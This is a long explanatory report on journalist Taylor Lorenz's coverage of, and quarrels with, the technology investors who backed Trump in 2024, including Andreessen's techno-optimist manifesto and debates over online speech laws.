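# Taylor Lorenz on the tech industry's turn to the right

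## Who Taylor Lorenz is and what happened in Silicon Valley in 2024

Taylor Lorenz is an American journalist who covers internet culture. She writes about the people who earn a living online, the platforms they depend on, and how companies and political campaigns use both. She worked at the New York Times from 2019 to 2022 and then at the Washington Post, and since October 2024 she has published an independent newsletter, User Mag. In 2023 and 2024, some well-known technology founders and investors moved toward Donald Trump. They are usually called the tech right, a term for founders, investors and writers in the technology industry who openly back right-wing politics. Lorenz had publicly quarrelled with some of these investors years earlier. She has since written and spoken about the tech right's politics, its enthusiasm for building technology as fast as possible, and the media its members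 fund and run.

Lorenz left newspapers while these events were under way. Most of her writing about the tech right since the 2024 election is therefore independent commentary with declared opinions, and readers have to weigh it as such.

### Lorenz's beat and outlets

Lorenz told Walt Hickey in *Taylor Lorenz on User Magazine* (2024) that she started as a blogger, worked as a social media editor, and switched to full-time reporting in 2017. She went on to work for the Daily Beast, The Atlantic, and then the Times. A Times story from February 2020 gives a fair idea of her beat. She covered the billionaire Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign through the people who ran Instagram meme accounts, and found that the campaign was paying them to run advertisements made to look like private messages.

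In March 2022 she joined the Post as a columnist on technology and online culture. Columnists there had more room for personal expression than reporters, but Lorenz mostly wrote reported articles, according to NPR's *Taylor Lorenz leaves 'Washington Post' after rift with editors* (2024). While at the paper she published a book, *Extremely Online* (2023), on the rise of the content creator industry (a content creator, or influencer, is a person who builds an audience online and earns money from it). In 2024 she launched a podcast, Power User, in partnership with Vox Media. She says she owns the show outright.

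User Mag continues the same beat with fewer constraints. Its mission statement contrasts how people use technology with "corporate earnings and boardroom conflicts", the usual material of technology journalism. In an October 2024 interview with Parker Molloy, who writes the newsletter The Present Age, Lorenz said the publication would focus less on shake-ups on Facebook's board and more on how technology affects culture, business and politics.

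Her first post after the launch announcement was about an account for fans of the cartoon dog Snoopy that had endorsed Trump in a long message, angering other Snoopy fans. Lorenz used it to discuss anonymous fan accounts that slowly mix political messages into harmless material. She told Molloy that readers tend to ignore serious articles about the far right, and that a funny story gets them to reconsider where their information comes from.

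The investors and executives of the tech right are a marginal part of Lorenz's beat. User Mag has a long list of her past stories for new subscribers. It includes Elon Musk twice, for what Lorenz calls his lies about a stalking incident and for his takeover of Twitter, and Facebook for hiring a Republican consulting firm to smear TikTok. It includes no venture capital firms. Lorenz chose the stories and calls them a fraction of her work, so the list can't establish what she did or didn't cover, but it is decent evidence of what she wanted to be known for in October 2024. The same statement also defines her subject as "who has power on the internet and how that power is being wielded", which is broad enough to include the investors.

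Lorenz left the Post in the middle of the campaign. In August 2024, the paper opened a review after she shared a selfie from a White House event with Joe Biden in the background and the caption "War criminal :(", which she first denied and later called a joke. The Post announced no findings, and she resigned on October 1, the Associated Press reported in *Reporter Taylor Lorenz exits Washington Post after investigation into Instagram post* (2024). Lorenz told Molloy that she had already decided to go independent at the end of June or the start of July.

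Lorenz published nothing in the Post after the review began, and for this report that gap matters more than the reasons for it. One of her last articles there, from the start of August, was about the hundreds of influencers the Democrats had invited to their convention. She was on the staff of a national newspaper in June and July, when the best-known investors declared for Trump, but the paper carried nothing by her during the last stretch of the campaign, the vote or the period since. Her work since the election is spread across User Mag, Power User, interviews and freelance pieces such as "Rise of the Bro-Casters", which The Information, a technology news site, published on November 23, 2024.

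Lorenz launched User Mag independently, as its only writer, and told subscribers that their $9 a month covered her rent and health care as well as her reporting. Established newspapers, magazines and broadcasters had expected her to cover a bad bill or an online smear campaign as though she had no view of it, but in User Mag she promised to state her perspective openly. She told Hickey that she wanted people to see her as a content creator, and that she had attended the Democratic convention as one and got far more access than colleagues with press credentials.

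Lorenz's objections to the tech right do not come from a general dislike of technology. In the conversation with Hickey, she opposed both the law under which TikTok faced a ban from January 2025 and the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to restrict what minors see online. She considered both forms of censorship and blamed the real harm on monopolies that harvest data. She named AI as the biggest development in her field over the previous year. She said most creative work made with it was garbage, but found it exciting that the tools let more people make things. Some of her later remarks go further. *Taylor Lorenz* (Zickgraf, 2026), an unfriendly opinion piece for the site UnHerd, relays a profile in The Free Press in which she said that Musk had improved X (formerly Twitter), which she had once called "the Nazi app", and complained that "doomsday cultists" on AI keep getting media tours. These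 quotations are second-hand and come from a critic, but they suggest that her views on technology should be considered separately from her views on the people who own it.

### Where the term "tech right" comes from

Lorenz did not invent the label "Tech Right." RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* tentatively traces it to *Understanding the Tech Right*, a 2023 newsletter post by the right-wing writer Richard Hanania. Two critics of the industry, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the academic Émile Torres, had been warning about a group of futurist philosophies they called TESCREAL. Hanania thought they had noticed something real but found the acronym ugly, so he jokingly proposed "Tech Right" instead.

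Hanania bases his definition of the tech right on a simplified scheme in which conservatives accept hierarchy and resist change, while liberals resist hierarchy and want change. The tech right accepts inequality and wants change. Hanania derives most of its other views from that combination: support for free markets, enthusiasm for Bitcoin, hostility to affirmative action and a belief that biology explains much of why individuals and groups fare differently. He distinguishes the group from libertarians because it will spend public money on science and is strict on crime. He also distinguishes it from ordinary conservatives, since Musk, for instance, favored legal immigration, and the group generally welcomes the reproductive technologies that many religious conservatives oppose. He reported no single view on AI within the group, though some members thought that people who fear catastrophe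 from it had a good argument.

Hanania wrote the essay as a sympathizer who hoped the newcomers would strengthen the right, and he wrote it before the alliance with Trump. He listed Musk and the investors David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale as major supporters of Ron DeSantis, the Florida governor who ran against Trump for the Republican nomination. The essay is thin evidence about the industry. Hanania had never worked in technology, and he drew on public statements, personal acquaintance and a poll of his own readers. He also conceded that most technology entrepreneurs were not conservative.

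Balaji Srinivasan, a cryptocurrency investor whom Hanania had named as a member of the tech right, questioned the label. In an interview quoted in *Neither Left nor Right but Tech*, he said it described a position relative to the Democrats of the day. He thought that after the election the same people might find themselves on "the internationalist left of the Republicans". A week before the vote, Hanania published *The Catturd to Silicon Valley Billionaire Pipeline Must Be Broken* (2024), whose title refers to a popular pro-Trump account on X. He wrote that he had expected the tech right to make conservatives smarter, but had failed to anticipate how associating with right-wingers would affect the tech right.

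### From the Sacks fundraiser to the inauguration

In 2016 Peter Thiel was the only prominent technology investor who publicly supported Trump, and his speech at the Republican convention caused a stir. Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Shaun Maguire, who all backed Trump in 2024, supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, as Jessica Mathews recalled in her Fortune article *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump* (2024). Her article is the fullest contemporary account of the split.

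The events people usually have in mind began in June 2024, when Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump at his house in San Francisco. Sacks is a venture capitalist, an investor who buys stakes in young companies, usually with money pooled from others, and he co-hosts a popular podcast called All-In. The fundraiser reportedly brought in $12 million. Mathews thought the setting mattered more than the sum, because the event exposed a division in a famously liberal city that had mostly stayed hidden.

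Silicon Valley's shift toward Trump sped up in July. On July 13 a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed him within an hour, according to The New York Review of Books. The magazine counted about a dozen other senior Silicon Valley figures who had declared their support by the time it went to press. On July 15, the first day of the Republican convention, Sacks spoke and Trump chose JD Vance as his running mate. Vance had briefly been a venture capitalist, and Thiel had nurtured his career.

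That same week Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in a video. They run Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, one of the most influential venture capital firms. The year before, Andreessen had published a manifesto for unrestrained technological growth. Individual investors had been arguing about politics online for years, and few people in the industry paid much attention. This was different because the firm itself published the video, and founders depend on such firms for money. Merci Grace, a former head of growth at the messaging company Slack, wrote that she felt betrayed. Several other founders and insiders told Mathews that an endorsement from the firm crossed a line.

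It is hard to say how widely the industry shared that anger. Anu Duggal, whose fund invests in companies founded by women, gathered more than a hundred female founders for a two-day event that began the day after the video appeared. She said the endorsement hardly came up and some people seemed almost unsurprised.

Biden withdrew on July 21, and Vice President Kamala Harris, who comes from the Bay Area, took his place. Her supporters in the industry also organized, and some investors formed a group called VCs for Kamala. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, said he was giving $7 million to a political committee that backed her, and Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta, and the veteran investor Ron Conway endorsed her. Sequoia Capital, one of a16z's main rivals, was itself divided. Maguire and Doug Leone supported Trump, Michael Moritz had long given to Democrats, and the firm announced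 that it would take no side. Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist who once managed a Bloomberg mayoral campaign, told Mathews that the mood was "a lot more mixed" than in Trump's earlier races. That seems to describe the summer of 2024 better than a wholesale move to the right does.

People still disagree about why it happened then. Mathews gave a financial explanation. Interest rates began to rise in 2022, and stock market debuts, one of the main ways for investors to cash out, nearly stopped. The other main way is to sell a startup to a larger company, and Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, was challenging big acquisitions; Adobe gave up a $20 billion purchase of the design company Figma. Cryptocurrency businesses had a separate grievance against Gary Gensler, Biden's chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Tusk, who planned to give to Harris and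 so had no obvious motive to flatter Trump's record, thought investors were voting on their own experience of the two presidencies. Hanania, writing a year earlier, gave a cultural explanation, in which entrepreneurs stayed out of politics until progressive activism, a hostile press, disorder in San Francisco and long pandemic restrictions drove them into it. The financial explanation better accounts for why the break came under Biden, but it fits Musk less well, because his complaints, as Hanania described them, were about lockdowns and speech.

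Trump won on November 5. Three days later The Information published Julia Black's article "How the Media Missed the Rise of the New Tech Right", so by then the business press had adopted Hanania's term. The chief executives of leading technology companies attended Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025. According to RealClearBooks, many observers saw their attendance as the culmination of a shocking shift by an industry that had sided with Democrats for decades.

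The picture from the ceremony includes two groups worth distinguishing. Sacks, Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz had committed to Trump in June and July, when he might still have lost and backing him could damage relationships. Maguire told Mathews that he had lost friends over his support for Trump. An executive who turned up in January was paying respects to a president who had already been elected and had power over the executive's company, and attendance alone doesn't make anyone a member of the tech right.

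Two days after the inauguration, Zeteo announced that Lorenz would write a column on the influence of Silicon Valley's billionaires. Mehdi Hasan, a former anchor at the cable channel MSNBC, founded the site. Semafor's *Progressive site Zeteo plans UK expansion* describes it as independent and "lefty". Before the column, Silicon Valley's investors had been one of many subjects Lorenz covered, and usually a minor one.

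## Lorenz's news reporting and the quarrels with investors

Lorenz had been arguing publicly with technology investors for more than four years when Zeteo announced her column. The arguments left a record of screenshots, a leaked recording and a formal correction. This record is useful because Lorenz was a party to all of the arguments, and many of the people who wrote about them were friends or opponents of someone involved.

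### Away and Clubhouse, July 2020

The first big quarrel began in December 2019, when the technology site The Verge published an investigation of Away, a venture-backed luggage startup. Former employees described very long hours and public reprimands on the company's internal chat, and supplied screenshots of messages from the chief executive, Steph Korey. She stepped down, then returned a few weeks later to share the job with a new co-chief executive, according to Normcore Tech's *Away we go* (2020), an even-handed account by a machine learning engineer. Many investors thought the investigation was a hit piece.

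At the end of June 2020 Korey, who was on maternity leave, posted a series of Instagram messages theorizing about why journalists target female founders. Lorenz, then at the Times, shared screenshots on Twitter. She called Korey the "disgraced former CEO" of Away, though Korey was still co-chief executive. She also called the posts "incoherent" and said Korey had no understanding of the news industry. Axios' *Tensions between tech industry and tech media boil over* noted the error about Korey's position and considered both the error and the word "incoherent" open to fair criticism.

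Balaji Srinivasan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, replied late on June 30 with a parody of Lorenz's tweet that described her as a "disgraceful current journalist". Jeremy Arnold's *What Journalists Say When No One is Watching* (2020) is the most detailed reconstruction of what followed. Arnold sided largely with the investors, and disclosed that most of his recent clients were in technology and that he had his own grievance against The Verge.

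Lorenz answered on July 1 that Srinivasan had been attacking her for months and trying to destroy her career. She attached a screenshot of his tweet, which someone had sent her because he had blocked her. The screenshot was cropped, which hid that he was copying her words. Srinivasan denied any earlier campaign. Arnold searched his account and found only two tweets that named or tagged her, posted back to back. He asked Lorenz for her evidence and got no answer, though he conceded that Srinivasan could have attacked her privately or without using her name. The search may well have missed something, because Slashdot's *Venture Capitalists' Critiques of Journalism Secretly Leaked to Journalists* describes a thread of several tweets in which Srinivasan called her a sociopath.

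That evening both joined a conversation on Clubhouse, an invitation-only live voice-chat app in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested $10 million. Lorenz left soon after Srinivasan arrived. Someone recorded an hour of the talk and leaked it to Vice, which published a story the next day. On the recording, Nait Jones of Andreessen Horowitz complained about "an influx of takedowns" of technology companies. Srinivasan denied harassing anyone and asked whether Lorenz was "afraid of a brown man on the street". Felicia Horowitz, Ben Horowitz's wife, said that Lorenz could not attack people and then cite her sex as a reason they could not reply.

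In passages quoted by Talking Biz News, Vice's reporters compared the conversation to Gamergate, the 2014 harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. They wrote that some speakers suggested Lorenz "must be punished". Arnold listened to the recording several times and offered $100 to anyone who could find the moment when somebody said so. He counted four people who spoke up for Lorenz, and calculated that two journalists and a former Wired editor spoke for about half the time.

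He has a point about the word "punished", but the group did discuss getting the Times to restrain Lorenz. Vice quoted Roland Martin, one of the journalists on the call, saying that her employer should tell her she had crossed a line. Martin added that in Srinivasan's place he would make that argument to her bosses.

Srinivasan then offered prizes in Bitcoin for the best memes about the episode and for the best legal analysis of the leak. Axios called his behavior childish taunting that could have become dangerous bullying. Arnold also thought the contest was a bad idea, but said none of the winning entries was about Lorenz alone. Meanwhile, a "cancel Taylor Lorenz" account had appeared on Twitter, according to The Verge's *Silicon Valley, Clubhouse, and the cult of VC victimhood*.

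Investors took the original tweet as proof of contempt. Srinivasan complained that reporters posted vitriol about the industry and then feigned neutrality in their articles. "We get it: you hate us," he wrote. "And you're competitors." Many people in technology already believed that the press had mocked their early alarm about the coronavirus, and they were furious that the Times planned to print the real name of Scott Alexander, a pseudonymous blogger with many readers in the industry. By Arnold's account, Ben Horowitz and other prominent figures spread a hashtag about ghosting the Times, advised their companies against talking to journalists, or did both. Arnold admitted that his side often assumed the case against technology reporters instead of proving it.

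Lorenz and her defenders saw organized harassment. The Verge reported a wave of it from venture capitalists and executives after her tweet. A well-known technology chief executive, whom the site did not name, said investors were trying to turn accountability for executives into a "cancel culture" problem. The Verge also said that reporters had relied increasingly on unhappy employees after the Wall Street Journal exposed the blood-testing company Theranos in 2015, while investors had business reasons to defend founders. The Verge was not neutral, since its own investigation had started the argument about Away.

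Elizabeth Spiers, who knew both Lorenz and Srinivasan, thought that people in technology often mistook critical coverage for malice. She also wrote, in *My New Band Is*, that much of the public can't tell commentary from reporting. Lorenz's tweet made the distinction harder to see because it was a personal opinion but also, as Normcore Tech pointed out, the opinion of a New York Times writer. The tweet was clearly contemptuous and the response clearly hostile, but there is less evidence that investors organized the abuse. The meme contest was organized, but the leaked hour of conversation contains an argument about journalism with some nasty remarks, and no plan to harass anyone.

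### The misattributed slur, February 2021

By early 2021, investors could speak to large audiences on Clubhouse while keeping reporters out, because anyone a speaker had blocked could not enter the room. Platformer's *In defense of blocking on Clubhouse* explained that many journalists could not get into Elon Musk's appearance on January 31 because Marc Andreessen, who had blocked most of the press corps, was made a speaker.

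On Saturday, February 6, Lorenz got into a room where the founders of Andreessen Horowitz were discussing GameStop, a video game retailer whose share price small investors on Reddit had driven up. She tweeted that Andreessen had openly used "the r-slur", an insult for people with intellectual disabilities, and that nobody had objected. In fact, Ben Horowitz had said the word, repeating a phrase some of the Reddit traders used for themselves while he asked a guest to explain the movement.

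Jones, who was moderating, corrected her on Twitter, saying that Andreessen had never used the word and that Felicia Horowitz had mentioned what the traders called themselves. Lorenz deleted her tweet and thanked him for clarifying that the speaker was Felicia, according to Fox News. On Tuesday she posted a formal correction that named Ben Horowitz and said, "I regret the error and deleted the tweet." Neither version explained that he had been quoting the traders. That omission seems worse than confusing two business partners, because a reader of the first tweet would have thought an investor had used the word as an insult.

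The journalist Glenn Greenwald wrote in ScheerPost's *The Journalistic Censorship Industry Suffers Well-Deserved Blows* (2021) that Lorenz had lied. Matt Taibbi called her "a dunce of historic proportions" in Racket News' *The War on Privacy*, but he too wrote that Andreessen had used the word, repeating the mistake Greenwald was attacking. Other critics complained that she had expressed regret without apologizing. Platformer, whose author is a friend of hers, reported that she had apologized. Her correction contains no apology to Andreessen, but it doesn't support the charge of lying either, since somebody in the room had said the word and she withdrew the claim about Andreessen when Jones challenged it.

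Her defenders thought the critics had overlooked the word itself. Ed Zitron, who works in public relations and knows Lorenz, argued in *Clubhouse Harassment, and Tech's Move from Enthusiast to Industrial Press* that the public had an interest in how people who control billions of dollars talk, and asked why nobody expected an apology from Horowitz. He also described a Clubhouse room called "Taylor Lorenz fans only", where people gathered to insult her while Andreessen was present. Andreessen's defenders said he was only listening, which Zitron considered tacit acceptance. Lorenz locked her Twitter account.

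Platformer instead argued that the incident showed the value of blocking, since people whose remarks strangers may misread have good reason to limit their audience. It expressed more reservations about the industry's growing enthusiasm for going direct, which means reaching the public through one's own channels instead of through reporters. Some of that enthusiasm, it wrote, had "a Trumpist cast" in treating reporters as enemies.

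### Musk suspends Lorenz's account, December 2022

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On December 14, he permanently banned an account that used public data to track his private jet, and Twitter changed its rules to forbid sharing someone's current location without consent. The next day he suspended several journalists who had covered the ban, including Drew Harwell of the Post. Musk accused them of doxxing him, which means publishing someone's identity or private details without consent. "Same doxxing rules apply to 'journalists' as to everyone else," he wrote, as Fortune (2022) reported.

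Lorenz, by then at the Post, was working with Harwell on an article about Musk, probably the stalking story on her User Mag list. They had emailed him without success. On Saturday, December 17, she tweeted at him that they had learned some information and wanted to discuss it. When she logged in later to look for an answer, she found a notice that her account was "permanently suspended". She told the Associated Press that Twitter gave her no specific reason, in a report the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *The list of banned journalists on Twitter grows*. Sally Buzbee, the Post's executive editor, said that Lorenz had "merely sought comment" and called the suspension arbitrary.

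Musk gave his reason on Sunday: "Temp suspension due to prior doxxing action by this account." Lorenz was back on Twitter shortly after noon Eastern time that day, according to Mediaite's *JUST IN*.

He did not say which action he meant. The most likely one appears in The Daily Beast's *Washington Post Reporter Asks Musk for Comment, Gets Suspended From Twitter*. On Friday, the day before the suspension, a woman complained to Musk that Lorenz had doxxed her in a Times article by linking to a public property listing for a house that influencers shared. Musk replied that "such shameful behavior will not be tolerated going forward". This somewhat supports his account, because it shows he was angry with Lorenz before she tagged him. But he had promised a rule for the future, and the suspension would have applied it to an article she published at her previous job. The timing also fits Lorenz's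 suspicion that her request for comment prompted the suspension, and it is impossible to tell which explanation is right without Twitter's internal records.

### What Lorenz reported at the Washington Post

Another possible reason for Musk's accusation was an April 2022 article, Lorenz's best-known piece for the Post on the online right. It identified Chaya Raichik as the owner of Libs of TikTok, a popular Twitter account that mocked left-wing people by reposting their TikTok videos. Lorenz identified her using earlier versions of the account and previous reporting. Raichik accused Lorenz of doxxing. Lorenz replied that the name was already public and that trolls had then published private details about Lorenz's own family. In February 2024 she interviewed Raichik for another article. The subject is relevant to the tech right mainly because Musk had promoted Libs of TikTok, as Mediaite noted.

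In May 2022 Lorenz reported that the Biden administration was pausing its new Disinformation Governance Board. She described right-wing influencers' attacks on its director, Nina Jankowicz, and argued that the administration had set her up to fail. Jankowicz resigned soon afterward.

A story from July 2023 has more to do with a technology owner's politics. In *Far-right Twitter influencers first on Elon Musk's monetization scheme*, Lorenz (2023) reported that the first users to receive a share of Twitter's advertising revenue appeared to be prominent far-right figures. Her evidence was their own tweets about the money. Ian Miles Cheong said he was getting $16,259 and the YouTuber Benny Johnson $9,546, according to The Daily Dot. Andrew Tate, who was facing charges of rape and human trafficking in Romania, said he had received more than $20,000.

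Kaplan and Gogarty (2023), writing for the liberal watchdog group Media Matters, made their own count the same day and found nine right-wing figures who had collected more than $80,000 between them. Musk said the payments covered the months since he had first promised them in February. Twitter said that a creator needed a paid subscription, at least three million views in each of the previous three months, and approval from a human reviewer. Doerrer (2023) pointed out in *Twitter influencer payouts start on the far right, neglecting brand concerns* that applications had not yet opened, so Twitter had presumably picked the first recipients itself.

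This is suggestive, but people who boast about a payment may not be typical of those who receive one. Lorenz allowed for that in a passage quoted by Nieman Lab (2023), where she referred to influencers who had "publicly revealed" that they were in the program. A full list of recipients would have shown whether Musk was favoring his political allies.

Lorenz appears to have written little or nothing for the Post about investors backing Trump. Her colleagues wrote much of the paper's coverage of Silicon Valley and Trump, and her own reporting on the owners of tech companies was mostly about Musk and Twitter.

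The quarrels are the best record from these years of how Lorenz and the investors treated each other, but they are much weaker evidence of why the industry's politics changed. Andreessen had shut out most reporters before Lorenz misquoted him, and he endorsed Trump more than three years later. Resentment of the press may have contributed to his endorsement, but these episodes alone can't show that it did.

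## Lorenz's commentary on the political turn and on accelerationism

### The "hard tech" post

After she went independent, Lorenz began to comment directly on the industry's political turn. In the User Mag post *Welcome to the age of Hard Tech*, published on August 4, 2025, she wrote that it was "undeniable" that Silicon Valley and the wider technology world had taken "a darker turn in recent years". Her comments there are very short and introduce an article by Mike Isaac of the New York Times.

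Lorenz quoted Isaac's sentence about a "more right-leaning crowd of tech elite" and young, very online founders who had turned against globalism and politics at work. She added that the change had "dovetailed" with a move into defense technology and surveillance software, and that it felt to her as if nobody was even pretending to want a better world anymore.

Isaac wrote the next five paragraphs. He described a "hard tech" era in which AI dominates, the perks have shrunk and the center of the industry has moved north to San Francisco. He wrote that the region was no longer a "political monoculture" because a contingent of investors and entrepreneurs had spurred a shift to the right, and that weapons development had become a fashionable investment. He also used the word "Liberaltarian", which two Stanford political economists coined for the industry's habit of sounding liberal on some social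 issues while resisting regulation of business. The attribution matters because Isaac was describing a contingent within the industry, while Lorenz was describing the industry itself.

Lorenz named no companies or contracts to support the link with defense and surveillance, and by writing "dovetailed" she claimed only that the two things happened together. She mostly pointed readers to other people's reporting. She suggested reading Isaac alongside an essay in Palladium magazine on "economic nihilism", and she linked to a Vanity Fair feature in which an entrepreneur said some people were using Christianity to get closer to Peter Thiel. The news rundown at the end of the post is for paying subscribers.

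### Why Lorenz thinks executives courted Trump

Lorenz had explained herself at more length that January in The Globe and Mail's *Influencers in the White House*, where she talked to Vass Bednar, who hosts a Canadian technology podcast. They talked a week after the inauguration and five days after Zeteo announced Lorenz's column.

Lorenz said liberals had championed technology companies during the Obama years, then felt betrayed because they believed Facebook had helped put Trump in office. The backlash lasted into the early 2020s. By 2025, she said, executives expected lucrative government contracts and friendly regulators from Trump and were "just there to kiss the ring". Bednar asked whether the executives had an ideology beyond lower taxes and deregulation. Lorenz thought they wanted cultural capital and power. She said Musk had pioneered the "CEO influencer", a chief executive who builds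 a personal following and uses it to challenge the media, attack enemies and push political beliefs.

This is a good account of the executives who turned up in January, and it draws on what Lorenz knows best. It is less helpful on the investors who endorsed Trump the previous summer. Her examples were Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who all run large companies. Only Musk had backed Trump before the vote.

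She also gave two different answers about who was in charge. Early on she said that technology billionaires were "pulling the strings and controlling the presidency". Later she said that Trump would let them fight among themselves "while he retains the ultimate control". The two claims imply different outcomes when the industry and Trump disagree.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and e/acc

Marc Andreessen set out what he wanted from politics in a manifesto in October 2023, nine months before he endorsed Trump. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (2023) describes it as 5,200 words in 15 parts, with a vision of 50 billion people settling other planets. Andreessen uses "techno-optimism" to mean the belief that technological growth solves most human problems. In his view, free markets produce the technology, growth pays for everything else people value, and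 AI speeds up the process.

Andreessen argued that AI could prevent many deaths, for instance through new cures and fewer car crashes, so a rule that slows AI down leaves some people to die who would otherwise have lived. He called such deaths "a form of murder", a phrase 404 Media used in its headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*.

He wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. He thought a campaign of demoralization had operated for sixty years under names such as "existential risk" (the possibility that something wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), "sustainability", "social responsibility", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety" (the usual name for the teams that police abuse on online platforms). He also listed the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should face limits until there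 is good evidence that it is safe.

Andreessen is right that delay can lead to deaths, and regulators don't always count them. But he counts only the deaths that AI would prevent. People who favor a safety test think AI might also cause deaths, and the test is meant to find out whether it would. If he is wrong about those deaths, the same reasoning would make haste a form of murder. Taken literally, his argument would rule out even modest regulation, because any regulation causes some delay.

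Andreessen denied that his philosophy was political or utopian. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, argued that it was both. The manifesto was political in that it took a position on regulation, but it did not endorse a party, and its admirers did not have to be on the right. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics blogger Noahpinion endorsed it as the kind of enthusiasm needed after "the gloomy 2010s", though he disagreed with some of it and preferred to define techno-optimism in his own words.

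Much of this was already circulating online. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement whose members want technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible with little regulation. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay in The New Atlantis, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several users replied asking what e/acc was. Andreessen, one of the industry's most powerful investors, later backed what had been an internet joke by naming Beff Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. His firm was still promoting the manifesto on January 1, 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 podcast episode, under the heading "Perennial".

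### What Lorenz has said about accelerationists and doomers

Lorenz has said little on record about accelerationism. Her clearest comment is in *Why Are Silicon Valley's Utopians Prepping for Collapse?*, a podcast episode by Gil Duran, a journalist who runs the newsletter The Nerd Reich. They apparently recorded it at the end of July 2025, since Duran mentioned an essay on superintelligence that Zuckerberg had posted that day. Lorenz said that the people in government and the billionaires who "really run our political system" were "accelerationists that just want this to happen as soon as possible". She said they wanted to control the technology and get richer from it, and that "they just think all technological progress is for good".

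The last remark is a blunt but fair summary of the manifesto's outlook. But Lorenz mentioned neither the manifesto nor e/acc, and she seems to have used "accelerationist" in the ordinary sense of someone in a hurry. She didn't address Andreessen's claim about lives lost to delay. Other critics have written at length about the movement's philosophy, and their arguments shouldn't be credited to her.

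Her own worry about fast AI development was who gains from it. She expected AI to worsen inequality and thought it was already eliminating jobs in media, entertainment, marketing and consulting. In her view, AI often can't do a person's whole job but can do enough of it for a boss to lay that person off. She also expected governments to use AI for surveillance and policing, which would make people less free as they became poorer.

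Lorenz and Duran were discussing Zuckerberg's compound in Hawaii, which has an underground shelter and has cost more than $300 million. When Duran said that billionaires who call themselves techno-optimists seem to be pessimists in private, Lorenz replied, "They're techno-doomers." She asked why these executives would need to opt out of the future they sell if it were really so good. Most people who follow AI use "doomer" differently, for someone who thinks that advanced AI may kill or disempower humanity.

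It is a good debating point but weak evidence of what the executives believe, because a man as rich as Zuckerberg can afford to prepare for disasters he considers very unlikely. Guthrie Scrimgeour, who investigated the compound for Wired, suggested on the same episode that billionaires' plans for the future do nothing about inequality, so it makes sense for them to keep spending on security.

The main evidence of what Lorenz thinks of doomers in the usual sense is the second-hand remark about "doomsday cultists" that UnHerd relayed. She took up the subject in a May 2026 episode of her podcast, *Silicon Valley Is Losing Control w/ Brian Merchant* (2026). Merchant wrote a history of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The episode's notes mention burning data centers, people celebrating an attack on Altman's house, and the connection between fear of AI and distrust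 of capitalism. They also list "AI doomers and effective altruism" as a topic. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI risk. The notes don't establish what Lorenz thinks of doomers. The interest in capitalism matches what she told Duran, and someone who blames the owners could reasonably be impatient with both accelerationists and doomers.

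That would also explain why Lorenz still considered herself a techno-optimist. When Bednar asked her about it at the end of the January interview, she said, "Yes, I am," and blamed the people who control technology and a "capitalist fever dream" rather than technology itself. Andreessen also calls himself a techno-optimist, so one can infer little about a person's politics from the label.

### Online speech laws

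Lorenz says much more about laws on online speech than about e/acc, and she and the investors sometimes oppose the same kind of rule. She made a practical argument against age checks to Hickey in 2024, saying that a site has to check everybody to find out who is 16. Adults would then have to scan their faces or link a government ID to their accounts, and anonymity would disappear. She noted that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported such laws, and she said it hoped to use them to restrict discussion of reproductive health care.

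By July 2025 she was telling Duran that technology billionaires were "on board with" age verification because it would let them harvest biometric data. The host's notes for *Do Tech Billionaires Want Us Dead?*, an episode of Team Human, another podcast she appeared on, describe the Kids Online Safety Act similarly. The industry's record is more mixed. Meta has lobbied to make app stores check ages, but NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, has sued to block several states' laws.

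Andreessen and Lorenz are both suspicious of rules made in the name of safety. He put "trust and safety" on his list of enemies, and she thinks that politicians use children's safety as cover for censorship. But she has also called for comprehensive data privacy laws and for the government to rein in monopolies, while investors' complaints about Biden centered on his antitrust officials. Lorenz told Hickey that the government seemed unwilling to do anything about Google and Meta. That was unfair, because the Federal Trade Commission was suing Meta at the time, and two months earlier a federal judge had ruled, in a Justice Department case, that Google held an illegal monopoly in search.

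### How far Silicon Valley moved to the right

Lorenz called the industry's darker turn undeniable, but donation figures from the first half of 2024 cast doubt on a general move to the right. In June of that year, Pirate Wires (2024) counted political donations by Silicon Valley's most influential venture capitalists. They had given $11.9 million to Democrats and $2.8 million to Republicans, or $4.29 to Democrats for every dollar to Republicans. Their donations to Republicans had collapsed since 2021 and 2022.

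Pirate Wires has an interest in the subject because its founder, Mike Solana, was also an executive at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm. It published its count on June 19, before the July endorsements and less than two weeks after David Sacks's fundraiser. The fundraiser reportedly raised $12 million, over four times what Pirate Wires had found for Republicans so far that year. Either most of that money came from people outside the sample or it had not yet appeared in the records.

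Over the longer period of 11 years, the same class of investors gave only about 20% more to Democrats than to Republicans, and Democrats received more in seven of those years. Leading investors' donations were therefore less solidly Democratic than the story of a sudden conversion suggests.

After July the totals changed enormously, mainly because Musk spent more than $250 million on electing Trump and other Republicans, over twenty times what Pirate Wires had counted for Democrats. A full-cycle total that includes him would show an industry leaning heavily to the right, but it would mostly reflect his spending.

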